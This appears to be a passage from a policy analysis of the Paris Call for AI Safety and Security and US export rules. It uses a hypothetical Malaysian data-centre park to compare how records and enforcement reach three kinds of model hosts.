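On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies made a broader promise by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

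If OpenAI alerted the other Paris Call signatories to an attack in progress, they could react within hours instead of waiting months for a formal request. But the call adds very little enforcement. Each signatory decides for itself what to report, and the others have no agreed way to check or punish it. The signatories OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already monitor their own services, and the call does not bind a small host that runs open-weight models and keeps no logs.

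### Three hosts in one Malaysian park

Suppose three companies occupy neighbouring halls in a Johor data-centre park. The first is the Malaysian subsidiary of a large American cloud provider. The second is a local company that owns 1,000 H100 chips and runs open-weight models on them. The third is also local and runs the same models on Huawei Ascend chips that it bought from China.

| Duty | American cloud's subsidiary | Local firm with American chips | Firm with Chinese chips |
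|---|---|---|---|
| Identify large Chinese customers and their owners | November rule | November rule, most effective if the firm wants more chips | No rule tied to its chip purchases |
| Monitor use | The developer's contract for closed models; the parent's policy for others | The firm's own policy | The firm's own policy |
| Hand over records | American court order to the parent | Request to Malaysia | Request to Malaysia |
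| Cut off a named customer | Order to the parent, or its own policy | Threat to its chip supply | Sanctions or pressure through banks |
| Admit inspectors | Malaysia must help, but a refusal would harm the parent | Malaysia must help, but a refusal may cost the firm chips | Malaysia must help, and a refusal costs little |

The November rule exempts American-owned buyers from the licence for Malaysia, so officials usually cannot demand customer checks or agreed inspections before the subsidiary buys more chips, as they can with the local firm. They can instead enforce duties through the subsidiary's parent, which holds American assets and must obey American courts.

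Suppose someone who is not Chinese uses a model in this park to help attack a hospital in Ohio, and investigators trace the requests to one of the three halls. If the trail leads to the American subsidiary, a court can order the parent to hand over the account details, the payment record and any prompts it kept. The investigators may have a name within weeks if the customer signed up with a real one.

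If the trail leads to the local firm with American chips, the investigators need Malaysia's help. Washington could threaten to block the firm's next chip order, but the firm has not broken the November rule, because the attacker had no Chinese parent company and used a small fraction of one machine's time. Officials could still refuse the firm's next licence because it kept no records. A firm planning to expand might start a log to avoid that, but the log would help only with future attacks.

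Even that threat is missing with the third firm, although the American government claims some authority over its hardware. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach export controls, as Miller & Chevalier note. So the firm may already be breaking American law in Malaysia, and the bureau could blacklist it. Blacklisting would cut the firm off from American goods such as networking equipment and software, which it may not need, and might make its bank wary of dealing with it. But none of this would oblige the firm to disclose who sent the prompts, and Malaysian law doesn't require it to know.

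Outside enforcement therefore works best on the American subsidiary, which probably already has the most lawyers and compliance staff, and worst on the firm with Chinese chips. It also gives the second firm a reason to buy Chinese chips. If American officials refuse its next licence because it will not name the users behind a reseller, it can fill its next hall with Ascend chips, provided they run its models well enough. An American refusal would then matter less to it, and only Malaysia could require it to keep a log.
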